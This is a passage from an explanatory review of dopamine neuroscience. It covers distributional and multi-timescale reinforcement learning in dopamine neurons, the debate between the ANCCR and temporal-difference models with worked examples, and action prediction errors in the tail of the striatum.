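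Dabney and colleagues then treated the reversal points and slopes of 39 cells as a set of expectiles and searched for the distribution of rewards that would best explain them. They left out one other cell because no reward had made it fire faster, so it had no slope for positive errors. The distribution they recovered had several peaks, in roughly the same places as the real one. The same procedure failed on simulated neurons that followed ordinary TD learning. For the main result, they searched only reward amounts within the range the mice had received. Without that restriction, the results were similar but more variable.

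### Could something else make the neurons differ?

Reversal points estimated from one half of the trials predicted those from the other half reasonably well (r = 0.58). Random noise, the simplest rival explanation, would also make reversal points differ from cell to cell, but those differences would not be consistent between halves.

Permanent differences between cells are harder to rule out. Dabney and colleagues simulated dopamine neurons that all carry the same error. Each cell adds a constant amount of its own firing and has a maximum firing rate. To their surprise, noise made the cells' reversal points look different, and these differences stayed the same from one half of the data to the other. But the simulated cells that looked optimistic had shallower slopes for positive errors, the opposite of what was found in real neurons. Several other rival models also fail to produce the correlation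 between slope and reversal point. Much of the case that dopamine neurons learn a distribution therefore depends on that correlation.

The correlation could be an artefact of fitting straight lines to cells whose responses flatten out for large rewards. Dabney and colleagues repeated the analysis with curves that flatten and still found the correlation. The slowest-firing cells might also look optimistic only because dopamine neurons have little room to reduce their firing, which would flatten the slope for negative errors. But the slopes had no significant relation to the cells' resting rates (r = 0.18, p = 0.29).

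The time window Dabney and colleagues chose also matters. In the first 200 milliseconds, the neurons responded to every reward, however small, which they attribute mainly to the click of the water feeder. They therefore counted impulses only from 200 to 600 milliseconds. This choice is reasonable, but without it few cells would have had a reversal point to measure. In 2016, Uchida's laboratory had published an analysis of the same task titled *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*. Most earlier studies reported averages across cells, which hide the differences between them. The 2003 study of reward probability mentioned some variety between neurons, but only in a footnote.

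Most of the cells came from different recording sessions, so they might have differed in optimism because a mouse expected more water on some days than on others. If so, its licking before the water arrived should have been related to how optimistic that day's cell looked, but it was not. In one case, four neurons recorded simultaneously also differed in optimism.

None of these checks shows how the brain would keep the predictions apart. For a distribution to form, each dopamine neuron has to update mainly the prediction from which its own error is computed. If every error updated every prediction equally, all the predictions would converge on one number. In simulations the wiring could be quite loose, provided each group of predictors projected mostly back to the part of the VTA that updated it. But dopamine fibres branch very widely in the striatum, which makes separate loops harder to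 imagine. *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* (Matias, 2025), a conference poster, proposes that widely branching neurons can still support distributional learning.

The tests also used simple rewards that ended the trial, and in that case the TD and Rescorla-Wagner rules give the same error. The results at the time of reward therefore support distributional TD learning and a Rescorla-Wagner rule with unequal learning rates equally well. The full distributional TD rule needs a random sample from the next state's predictions, and none of these experiments tested that step. Tano, Dayan and Pouget (2020), in *A local temporal difference code for distributional reinforcement learning*, proposed an alternative that uses only local information.

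Recordings from monkeys offer some independent support. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, also had diverse value predictions, which correlated with unequal responses to positive and negative errors. The neurons also differed in how fast they learned from the two kinds of error. This evidence matters because the theory is about learning, and the mouse data came from animals that had finished learning. But because these are cortical cells, they don't show where the differences among dopamine neurons come from.

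Some of the variation among dopamine neurons may be unrelated to optimism. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues labelled individual neurons after recording them and found that distinct populations encoded information about reward and behaviour differently (*Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, 2024). Other laboratories have found dopamine neurons tuned to movement or sensory events. A mixture of cell types would not by itself produce the correlation that Dabney and colleagues found, but it could add to the variation among neurons.

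### The spread of rewards in the striatum

If dopamine neurons drive learning of a whole reward distribution, the striatum should store that distribution. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for it with Neuropixels, thin probes that record from many cells at once. They trained mice to associate odours with water rewards, and varied the average and variance of the rewards separately. They also paired different odours with the same distribution, so that they could distinguish a response to variance from a response to a particular smell.

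Striatal activity carried information about the variance, whichever odour had signalled it. When Lowet and colleagues destroyed the dopamine input to the striatum, this information became disorganised, but the representation of the average survived. The disruption fits the distributional theory, but the survival of the average is hard to explain with ordinary TD learning, in which dopamine's main function is to train the striatum to represent the average. Perhaps another input can maintain it, or the remaining dopamine was enough.

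They then imaged the striatum's two main cell types separately and controlled each with light. D1 neurons carried more information about the upper end of the reward distribution, and D2 neurons about the lower end. This is what dopamine's opposite effects on the two types would suggest, since D1 neurons should learn more from positive errors and so become optimistic. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 4* (2025), a summary of a talk by Lowet, describes the work as causal evidence that the brain computes a full distribution of value.

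The causal evidence shows that the striatum's record of variance depends on dopamine, but not that individual dopamine neurons must be optimistic or pessimistic. In a model from *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, D1 and D2 neurons hold separate predictions and learn from the same error, but each type has its own learning rates for positive and negative errors. This model captures some of the spread even if all dopamine neurons send the same signal. Dabney and colleagues had considered a similar arrangement and concluded that it might operate alongside differences among dopamine neurons. They argued that it could not be the only mechanism, because it doesn't explain why a dopamine neuron's slopes correlate with its reversal point.

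### Many discount factors at once

An average also mixes up the size of a reward with its delay. Take a learner with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and another with 0.5:

| Reward | Value if γ = 0.9 | Value if γ = 0.5 | First value divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 now | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 1 after five steps | 0.59 | 0.03 | 19 |
| 2 after five steps | 1.18 | 0.06 | 19 |

A learner with one discount factor can't distinguish a small reward now from a larger one later if both have the same discounted value. A brain that valued each reward with two discount factors could, because the ratio between the two values depends only on the delay. With enough discount factors, it could recover how much reward to expect at each future moment.

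Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, first showed the advantage in simulation. A program moved along a track of 15 states and had to report when a reward would arrive, whatever its size. It was more accurate when it used discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 together than when it used any one alone. The researchers then looked for a mixture of discount factors in dopamine neurons, using recordings that Kim and colleagues had made for their work on slow ramps.

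Eight mice learned that four odours signalled water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers analysed 50 of the 78 dopamine neurons they had recorded in this task, excluding those that failed criteria such as a minimum firing rate. On average, the burst at the odour was smaller when the wait was longer. Some neurons fired strongly only for the shortest wait, while in others the response faded gradually as the wait increased. The discount factors that best fitted the cells had a mean of 0.56 per second and a standard deviation of 0.21. Campbell and colleagues' own estimate was close to this mean.

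These results could explain why people and animals tend to discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and then less so, even if their brains use TD learning, which takes off a constant fraction per step. Most single neurons fitted the constant fraction better, but a mixture of neurons with different discount factors can look hyperbolic. If a brain averages a learner with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.3, a reward keeps 0.6 of its value after one second, 0.45 after two and 0.38 after three. It loses 40 per cent of its value in the first second, 25 per cent of the remainder in the second, and 16 per cent of what is left in the third.

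The mixture may also explain why dopamine ramps differ. In a second task, researchers recorded 90 neurons from 13 mice as each animal was carried along a virtual corridor towards water. Activity ramped up in 53 cells and down in 32. If all neurons use the same values, which double each second from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, a neuron with γ = 0.5 has an error of 0 throughout. With γ = 0.9 the errors are 0.2 and then 0.4, a rising ramp, and with γ = 0.3 they are −0.1 and then −0.2, a falling one. This explanation requires neurons with different discount factors to share one set of values, which must then be wrong for most of them. Masset and colleagues obtained similar fits from a model with separate values and a shared, imprecise expectation of when the reward would come. So the ramps are consistent with many discount factors, but we can't tell from them how the brain combines those factors.

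A better test is whether a neuron keeps its discount factor from one task to the other. Masset and colleagues recorded 43 neurons in both tasks, and the two estimates of each neuron's discount factor were correlated (r = 0.45, p = 0.0013). The correlation is moderate, but unreliable estimates would lower it, and it would be hard to explain if the differences between neurons were only noise. In an account by Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology, Masset says researchers had previously taken this variability for noise.

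The researchers could also use the neurons' response to the odour alone to estimate how long a mouse would have to wait. These estimates were better than those calculated with a single discount factor at all but the shortest of the four delays. The neurons' discount factors did not correlate with how the mice licked while they waited, so the study did not link them to behaviour.

Location may explain part of the variety in discounting. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, found that dopamine signals in different parts of the rat striatum reflect future rewards over different lengths of time. Enomoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals*, had reported differences by location in monkeys. Masset and colleagues found no relation between discounting and position, but they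 sampled few cells in the lateral midbrain. If discounting depends on location, several parallel TD learners, each serving its own region, would explain the data, and the brain would not need to combine them into one forecast.

### Size and timing together

An ideal forecast would cover the size and delay of a reward together. A cue might mean a small reward soon or a large one later, and separate lists of likely sizes and likely delays would not show which size goes with which delay. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) worked out a learning rule for this joint distribution, called time-magnitude reinforcement learning, in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, published in the same issue of *Nature* as Masset's study. The rule's predictions differ from one another in discount factor and in sensitivity to reward size.

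They used light to identify dopamine neurons in mice and found that the neurons varied significantly in both respects. They could calculate a map of how much reward was likely, and when, from the first 450 milliseconds of the neurons' response to a cue. The timing in these maps was correlated with the animals' anticipatory behaviour. This is a stronger link to behaviour than Masset and colleagues found, though a correlation can't show that the mice relied on the dopamine signal. They also simulated an animal foraging for food to show how a joint map helps when rewards or the animal's needs change.

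The sample is again small. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers used light to identify 43 neurons in six mice, and 17 of the neurons came from one animal. Estimating a two-dimensional map takes more data than estimating a single reversal point. Both 2025 studies found, in different cells and different laboratories, that dopamine neurons vary in how steeply they discount, so for now that finding is better established than the joint map.

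### Which came first?

In the 1990s, theorists recognised the TD error in existing dopamine recordings. In 2020, Dabney and colleagues started with the algorithm and looked for its signature in the brain. They derived the link between slopes and reversal points from the algorithm, and existing dopamine theory gave no reason to expect it. But the recordings were several years old, so the analysts could choose their time window and fitting method with the data in hand. The link was a real prediction, though the test was less strict than a new experiment with the analysis fixed beforehand.

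Machine learning influenced the other studies to different degrees. The link is clearest for Sousa, who told the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), the Lisbon institute where she did the work, that her project began about six years earlier with a talk by Matthew Botvinick, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the 2020 study. Lowet and colleagues also start from the success of distributional methods in machine learning. But the idea that the two striatal pathways together represent the spread of rewards came from neuroscience, a year before C51. In 2016, John Mikhael and Rafal Bogacz proposed in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* that D1 and D2 neurons could learn both the average reward and how much rewards vary around it.

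The idea of using many discount factors has an even longer history in brain research. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009), Kurth-Nelson and Redish built a learner out of many small agents, each with its own discount factor, and showed that the whole discounted hyperbolically. Engineers published a similar method for deep networks ten years later. Kurth-Nelson later joined DeepMind and was a lead author of the 2020 study. According to a press release for Masset's study, AlphaGalileo's *An algorithm reveals how our brain is motivated*, Alexandre Pouget in Geneva developed the mathematics and the team then applied it to Harvard's data. So the theory came before the analysis here too, but it did not come only from engineering.

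Distributional learning has more than one origin in computer science. Tetsuro Morimura and colleagues published methods for estimating the distribution of future reward in 2010, seven years before C51's results showed how much such methods could help.

These confirmations are not fully independent of each other. Uchida is an author of three of the four studies in mice, and two of those reused recordings from his laboratory. The 2020 finding needs firmer support before it can count as a validation of DeepMind's algorithm, which is how DeepMind has presented it. Dabney and colleagues proposed a more direct test. An experimenter would use light to activate only the optimistic dopamine neurons, or only the pessimistic ones, and check whether the animal's choices between safe and risky rewards shifted as the theory predicts.

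## Does dopamine signal reward prediction errors or likely causes of reward?

On balance, the evidence still favours a reward prediction error. The main rival is ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), a model in which dopamine signals whether an event is a likely cause of a meaningful outcome such as food. ANCCR and temporal-difference (TD) models predict much the same results in the classic experiments, so the choice between them depends on newer ones. Unannounced extra rewards weaken a mouse's response to a cue far more than announced ones do, and ANCCR can't explain the difference. But how much a mouse learns from each reward depends on the time between rewards, as ANCCR predicted and standard TD models did not.

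### Looking back from the reward

A person who falls ill after eating at a new restaurant will probably blame the restaurant and avoid it. Vijay Namboodiri, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, uses this example in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* to show that we can learn to predict the future by looking back. A learner that looks back waits until something important happens, then searches its memory for what came before. This should take less work than looking forward, which requires attaching a prediction to every cue in case a reward follows, because rewards are rarer than sights and sounds.

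Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, turned the idea into an algorithm in Namboodiri's laboratory. Every event leaves a memory trace that fades exponentially, so the size of a tone's trace shows how often and how recently the tone has sounded. At each reward the learner reads the tone's trace and updates an average, M(c←r), where c is the cue and r the reward. It also tracks the average size of the trace at all moments, M(c←–), which serves as the tone's base rate. The difference shows whether the tone comes before rewards more often than chance would produce:

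retrospective contingency = M(c←r) − M(c←–)

A mouse that hears the tone needs to know something else, namely whether a reward is coming. Bayes' rule gets from one to the other. If p(c|r) is the chance that the tone came before a given reward, and p(r|c) the chance that a reward follows a given tone, then p(r|c) = p(c|r) × p(r)/p(c). ANCCR makes the same conversion using its base rates:

prospective contingency = retrospective contingency × M(r←–)/M(c←–)

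The learner mixes the two into a net contingency, NC, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

NC = w × prospective contingency + (1 − w) × retrospective contingency

The last step scales NC by how much the reward matters and subtracts the part that other events already explain. If a light always comes before the tone, the tone loses some of its credit. Dopamine is supposed to signal the result, called the adjusted net contingency. A cue whose adjusted net contingency is high enough becomes meaningful in its own right, and the learner starts looking for its causes as well.

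The arithmetic is easier with simple counts than with fading traces. An hour has 360 ten-second slots, and a tone sounds in 30 of them, so p(c) is 30/360, or 0.083. In the first session in the table, a reward follows every tone within the same slot, and there are no other rewards. In the second, 30 more rewards arrive without a tone, each in its own slot. In the third, a reward follows only half of the tones.

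| Session | p(c\|r) | Retrospective contingency | p(r)/p(c) | Prospective contingency | NC if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tone brings a reward | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30 unannounced rewards added | 0.5 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Half the tones bring no reward | 1 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Unannounced rewards mainly weaken the backward association, because half of the rewards now have no tone before them. Omitting rewards weakens only the forward association.

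*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* explains that a learner whose memory traces fade too fast can't find causes that came long before the reward, and one whose traces last too long will mistake unrelated events for causes. ANCCR therefore adjusts how long its traces last according to the rate of events.

In simulations, Jeong and colleagues found that ANCCR reproduces the classic dopamine responses to cues, expected rewards and missing rewards, as well as blocking and the effects of reward size and probability. We therefore can't tell from the classic recordings which of the two signals dopamine carries.

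### Three tests in which the models disagree

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests on which the two models' predictions differ, and report that ANCCR did better on all of them. They measured dopamine release in mice with a fluorescent sensor in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for prediction errors is strongest.

In the simplest test, eight mice new to experiments received drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. A TD learner's prediction error is largest for the first drop. With one-second time steps and a drop worth 1, the learner comes to expect 1/12 of a drop per step, so the error falls from 1 to about 0.92. ANCCR predicts a rise, because a mouse with no memory of sugar water starts with a rate of zero. Dopamine release rose in every mouse as the drops continued. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need time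 to find out that they liked it. Their dopamine response was also larger after a longer gap between drops, whereas the simulated TD models predicted a smaller one.

In another test, a quarter-second tone always led to sugar water three seconds later, but the tones came at random, so a second tone sometimes sounded while the mouse was still waiting for the first drop. In the usual TD model, each tone restarts a fixed sequence of states. The second tone therefore moves the learner from a state close to the reward back to one further away, which gives a negative error. The mice instead showed a positive dopamine response to the second tone, weaker than the response to the first, as ANCCR predicts. But a TD learner with a state for "two drops on the way" would also have a positive error at the second tone, because a second drop is coming.

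In the third test, mice got one cue, then a second, then sugar water, while light silenced their dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Jeong and colleagues' TD simulations predicted that the mice would learn nothing and that dopamine would fall at the first cue. Instead, every mouse learned, and dopamine rose at the first cue. This seems to contradict Maes and colleagues, whose rats learned less about a sound when light silenced dopamine neurons at the cue that followed it. The reward may explain the difference. The rats got no food while learning about the sound, but the mice got sugar water on every trial, which caused a dopamine burst after the silencing. With long eligibility traces, that burst could have taught the mice about the first cue directly.

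### Extra rewards, announced and unannounced

Jeong and colleagues also added unannounced rewards between trials, as in the second row of the table. The dopamine response to the cue shrank faster than it did when reward no longer followed the cue. They counted this as evidence against TD models that cover only the time from cue to reward. That restriction matters because a TD learner that also assigns value to the time between trials can lose its response to the cue.

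Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, added the control that separates the two explanations. Thirty mice learned that odour A was followed by water 75 per cent of the time and that odour B never was. Odour A came on 40 per cent of trials, odour B on 20 per cent, and the rest were empty. One group then also got water, with no odour before it, on 75 per cent of the empty trials. A second group got the same extra water equally often, but always after a new odour, C. A third group carried on as before.

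Unannounced water made the mice lick less after odour A and reduced their dopamine fibres' response to the odour. Announced water did not change their licking and reduced the dopamine response only a little.

ANCCR predicts nearly the same large drop in both groups. Counting by trials, p(A) is 0.4 throughout. At first all the water follows odour A, so the retrospective contingency is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Once the extra water is added, odour A comes before only half of the water, so the contingency falls to 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, whether or not odour C announces the extra water. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's parameters and none gave the right pattern. They recorded dopamine activity in only eight mice with unannounced water and five with announced water, but the two groups differed clearly.

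In TD learning, the error at odour A is its value minus the value of the moment before it. If a drop of water is worth 1 and loses half its value over the delay between odour and water, odour A is worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. If the wait before a trial also halves the value of whatever the trial brings, and later trials are ignored, the wait is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.075 before the extra water begins. Unannounced water adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15. Announced water adds only half as much, because it comes after the delay that follows odour C.

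| Condition | Value of odour A | Value just before it | Error at odour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra water | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.3 |
| Unannounced extra water | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| Extra water after odour C | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.225 |

This arithmetic works only if the learner represents the time between trials in a suitable way. Qian and colleagues tried four representations. With no states between trials, the TD model predicted no change in either group. With a separate state for every moment between trials, it predicted a similar drop in both groups, because the current state always specified the time until the next water. A single state for the whole interval gave the right pattern, but only with much steeper discounting than other studies have found. The fourth representation used belief states and fitted best.

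### Belief states

A mouse can't see whether a new trial is about to begin. A learner with belief states deals with this by giving a probability to each situation it might be in. Its value is then the average of the values of those situations, each weighted by its probability:

V = b(1)V(1) + b(2)V(2) + …

Here b(1) is the probability that the learner is in hidden state 1, and so on.

Clara Starkweather and colleagues tested the idea in Uchida's laboratory in 2017. Mice smelled an odour and then waited for water for a time that varied from trial to trial. In one version of the task, water always came, and dopamine neurons responded less to it the later it arrived. In the other, water came on 90 per cent of trials, and the neurons responded more the later it arrived.

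A hidden state explains the reversal. If the water always comes, after one, two or three seconds with equal chance, it gets closer as the mouse waits, so value rises and later water produces a smaller error. If one trial in ten has no water, a longer wait also makes it more likely that the trial is dry. The chance that water is still coming is 0.9 at the start, 0.86 after nothing has come at one second, and 0.75 after nothing has come at two. Ignoring discounting and setting the water's value to 1, the error when it comes therefore grows from 0.1 at one second to 0.14 at two and 0.25 at three. A TD model that tracks only the time since the odour does not infer whether the trial is dry.

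Qian and colleagues applied belief states to the interval between trials. Their learner is either in a "wait" state, in which no trial can start, or in a "pre" state, in which one could start at any moment. It moves from "wait" to "pre" with a fixed probability per step. If that probability is 0.2 a second, the learner's belief that it is in the "pre" state is 20 per cent after one second and 67 per cent after five. Value therefore rises during the interval.

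The mice's licking supports this. After odour B, which meant no water for at least ten seconds, mice that had been getting unannounced water stopped licking and then gradually started again, as the rising value would suggest. A model with a single state for the interval does not produce this recovery. The model also predicts that mice that lick more just before odour A, and so presumably expect more water, will have a smaller dopamine response to it. Qian and colleagues call this correlation significant in the group with unannounced water, although the p-value they give with their figure is 0.057.

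Qian and colleagues had designed these belief states by hand, so critics could object that they chose the states to fit the data. They therefore also trained small neural networks that received only the odours and the water and learned to predict value from the TD error. The networks reproduced the dopamine results, and their internal activity came to resemble the belief states. This shows that a learner can find such states on its own, though Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a brain could not train itself the way they trained the networks. According to a commentary published with the study, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), the results reaffirm that dopamine neurons signal TD errors.

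### Rewards teach more when they are far apart

The strongest new evidence for ANCCR concerns the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues, also from Namboodiri's laboratory, taught groups of mice that a short tone led to sugar water. The groups differed only in the time between trials.

| Time between trials | Average trials needed to learn | Approximate total training time |
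|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When trials were 30 to 600 seconds apart, mice needed about an hour and a half of training to learn, regardless of how many rewards they received. A mouse given a tenth as many rewards therefore learned ten times as much from each. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials with one-minute gaps and after 3.6 with ten-minute gaps. The rule failed with one-hour gaps, for which it predicted learning within 1.3 trials.

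ANCCR implies such a rule because it updates p(c|r) only when a reward arrives but updates the base rates p(r) and p(c) all the time. Bayes' rule gives a sensible answer only if all three cover the same stretch of the past. If that stretch is 100 minutes and a reward comes every minute, it contains 100 rewards, and each should count for about 1 per cent of the average. If a reward comes every ten minutes, it contains ten, and each should count for about 10 per cent. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning* quotes Namboodiri as saying that he and his colleagues had expected their first experiments to prove this prediction wrong.

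Longer gaps between rewards had also meant longer gaps between trials, so Burke and colleagues separated the two. They kept the tones a minute apart and rewarded only half of them. The mice should have needed about 91 rewards to learn if the time between tones sets the rate of learning, or about 44 if the time between rewards does. They needed 45. Experiments with other groups of mice ruled out the number of trials per day, the total time spent in the apparatus and the overall rate of sounds as explanations. Mice that also got chocolate milk between trials learned about the sugar water almost as fast as those that did not, so the rate of learning depends mainly on the time between rewards of the same kind.

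TD models normally treat the learning rate α as a constant chosen by the modeller. The best TD model Burke and colleagues found, which gave value to the time between trials, needed more training time when trials were further apart. They then gave a TD model a learning rate that grows with the time between rewards. This model fitted the behaviour far better than the unmodified TD model, scoring 353 against 446 on a measure where lower is better. ANCCR scored 347. But nothing in the TD rule, which updates at every moment, explains why the learning rate should depend on the time between rewards.

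A rule for the learning rate doesn't necessarily determine what dopamine signals, because something else in the brain could set how much each error changes a synapse. Another of Burke and colleagues' results bears on the signal more directly. In mice rewarded on half the trials, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip at a missing reward appeared only after about 107. In TD learning, once a tone has gained value, the next missing reward should produce a dip. Dips are harder to detect than bursts, which may account for some of the delay, but the dips were still less than half their final size when the response to the tone had nearly stopped growing. A TD learner could behave this way if it learned when to expect a reward only after linking the reward to the cue, though this adds another assumption.

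### Can a TD model fit anything?

Jeong and colleagues call the state representations available to TD models "currently unfalsifiable", since a modeller can always try another. In The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, Namboodiri warns that the theory "could literally fit everything." In his own essay for The Transmitter, he adds that researchers use different TD models for different experiments and that, to his knowledge, no single version covers them all. He argues that researchers credit the whole family of models when one version succeeds, and can still hope for an unknown version even if every known one fails.

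He is right that the TD rule alone predicts very little. Qian and colleagues applied it to the same experiment with four state representations and got three different patterns. In Jeong and colleagues' test of the gaps between drops, their TD models predicted a smaller response after a longer gap, but a TD learner with a single waiting state predicts a larger one. Each second without a drop produces a small negative error, which lowers the value of waiting, so a drop after a long gap produces a slightly larger positive error.

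The choice of states does not explain every result, however. The same learner's response to sugar water still shrinks with repeated exposure, whereas the mice's response grew. For the TD rule to predict an increase, a modeller would have to assume that each drop makes a mouse expect more drops soon, and a mouse with that expectation ought to lick more after a drop. Joe Paton, who directs neuroscience at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that his group had repeated Jeong and colleagues' tests and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models. He thinks the original tests may have falsified one version of the theory but not the whole class. His group had not published this work at the time.

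*Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter by the leader of the group behind the teleport experiment, defends TD models and argues that a fair challenge must test a prediction shared by every TD model. The teleport experiment does this, because dopamine should respond briefly to a sudden change in value whatever the states are. Moving the mice away from the reward also caused a brief fall in dopamine, as the TD rule predicts. Jeong and colleagues say that ANCCR reproduces these results, but the essay reports that the signals their code generates do not match the recordings. ANCCR also needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a likely reward is missing than when an unlikely one is. Campbell and colleagues found a circuit that turns activity in D1 neurons into something like a TD error. This finding also supports TD models,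 and it does not depend on any model of the animal's states.

ANCCR also involves free choices, with 12 parameters and a time scale that its designers set from the interval between rewards. But it makes a definite prediction about announced and unannounced rewards, and that prediction was wrong. This makes ANCCR a good scientific theory in Namboodiri's sense, though probably not a correct one in its present form. Namboodiri also asks for one version of TD that explains all the experiments, and none does yet. Versions that use belief states are the most promising, because the same states have to explain both licking and dopamine, and because a network can learn them without help from a modeller.

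They also predict that the response to odour A would shrink further if odour C came closer to the extra water, because the water would lose less value over the delay and so make the wait between trials worth more. ANCCR gives no obvious reason to expect this, since odour A would still come before the same half of the rewards. Nobody had tested the prediction when Qian and colleagues published.

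## Does dopamine also teach things other than value?

Dopamine probably does teach things other than value. In the rearmost part of the striatum, called the tail, dopamine rises when a mouse makes a movement that the situation did not predict, regardless of reward, and the mouse becomes more likely to repeat that movement. Elsewhere, dopamine responds to surprising cues and flavours that don't change how much reward an animal gets. In both cases dopamine still carries a prediction error, but the error is not only about reward. A more radical claim is that dopamine carries no error at all and only sets how fast an animal learns. That claim depends heavily on one experiment in mice and conflicts with earlier results.

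### Learning to repeat an action

A reward prediction error can explain why an animal returns to an action that paid. It doesn't explain why animals also tend to repeat whatever they have done before. In 2019 and 2020, theorists proposed that habits have a teaching signal of their own, the action prediction error. It is the difference between the action taken and how strongly the situation already predicted that action:

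δₐ = a − A(s)

A(s) ← A(s) + εδₐ

Here a is 1 for the action the animal takes, A(s) is how strongly state s predicts that action, and ε is a learning rate. Suppose a mouse always turns left when it hears a certain sound, and ε is 0.1. The error is 1 on the first trial, 0.35 on the 11th and 0.12 on the 21st. Reward does not appear in the formula, so the error shrinks the same way whether or not turning left brings water.

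Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for this signal in mice learning to tell sounds apart. A mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard half a second of overlapping tones, mostly low or mostly high. One kind of sound meant there was water at the left port, and the other meant it was at the right.

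Mice needed the tail of the striatum to learn this well. When the researchers destroyed it in 11 mice before training, the mice learned more slowly than 10 controls and reached a lower final score. Nine mice that lost only the dopamine supply to this region had the same difficulty, though they moved between the ports as quickly as their controls.

The researchers measured dopamine release with a fluorescent sensor. In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed the water, as a reward prediction error should. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site. It also rose during these turns in an open arena with no task, and it did not respond to the sounds themselves.

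In the tail of the striatum, the response to the turn shrank over training (nine mice, p = 0.006). Changes in the animals' speed and turning angle did not account for the decline, so the response was not a pure movement signal. It was also smaller when the mouse had made the same choice at the same sound the time before. The researchers then replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so the mouse had to make a well-practised turn that the sound did not predict. The response to the turn grew, as the formula requires. In the ventral striatum, the response to the new sound was smaller than the response to the old one, because the new sound did not yet predict water.

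The signal was insensitive to reward. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum did not change significantly when the mice unexpectedly got three times the usual water or none, or when one port began to give three times as much water as the other. The researchers had left out eight mice because their recordings did show reward responses, which earlier studies had not found in this region. They examined six of the eight brains, and in all six the recording fibre had missed the tail of the striatum. The exclusions were probably right, but leaving out recordings because they respond to reward could make the region seem insensitive to reward when it is not. The movements, sounds and outcomes of the task explained only 5.5 per cent of the variation in the signal over a whole session, compared with 31.3 per cent in the ventral striatum.

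To test whether the signal teaches, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to release extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain. The light came on as the mouse poked the central port, on trials when the sound called for a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice increasingly chose that side. The light did not affect the choice on the trial when it came on, so the extra dopamine changed later choices rather than directly making the mouse turn. Extra dopamine at the side port, when the mouse learned whether it had won water, had no effect. In another test, where mice could choose freely between the ports, extra dopamine in the ventral striatum drew them to the port paired with stimulation, but extra dopamine in the tail did not.

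Repetition alone would not teach a mouse the task, because a mouse that chooses at random strengthens both turns equally. In the researchers' simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors stayed at chance. A learner with only reward prediction errors succeeded, and one with both learned faster because its habit system began to reinforce good choices once the reward system had learned them. The mice seemed to learn in the same way. Silencing the output cells of the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it increasingly disrupted choices once the mice were right about 65 per cent of the time.

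Dopamine in the same region of the same mice also rose in response to threats, and other laboratories have proposed that it signals errors in predicting danger. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons carry the two signals, but they did not test this.

### Learning which event follows which

Animals also learn connections between events that have no value. Psychologists show this with sensory preconditioning. A rat first gets cue A followed by cue B, without food. Next, B is followed by food while A is absent. When A is later presented alone, the rat goes to the food port, although A has never led to food.

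Ordinary TD learning can't explain this. In the first stage there is no reward and every value is 0, so the error when B follows A is 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0. In the second stage B gains value, but A is absent, so its value stays 0. The rat must have learned that A leads to B, and later used this to work out that food was coming. Researchers call this model-based learning, because the animal uses a model of which events lead to which.

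Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, tested whether dopamine matters for learning that one neutral cue predicts another. They found that this learning shows blocking, as learning about reward does. If one neutral cue already predicts another, rats learn little about a new cue that accompanies the first. Briefly activating the rats' dopamine neurons restored the learning, and suppressing the neurons prevented it in rats that would otherwise have connected the cues.

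Critics suggested that the extra dopamine had merely given the cues some value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* provides evidence against this, because the cues gained no value for its rats. But experiments that switch dopamine neurons on and off can't show that the neurons normally signal an error about neutral events. Dopamine might instead permit learning or make the animal pay attention.

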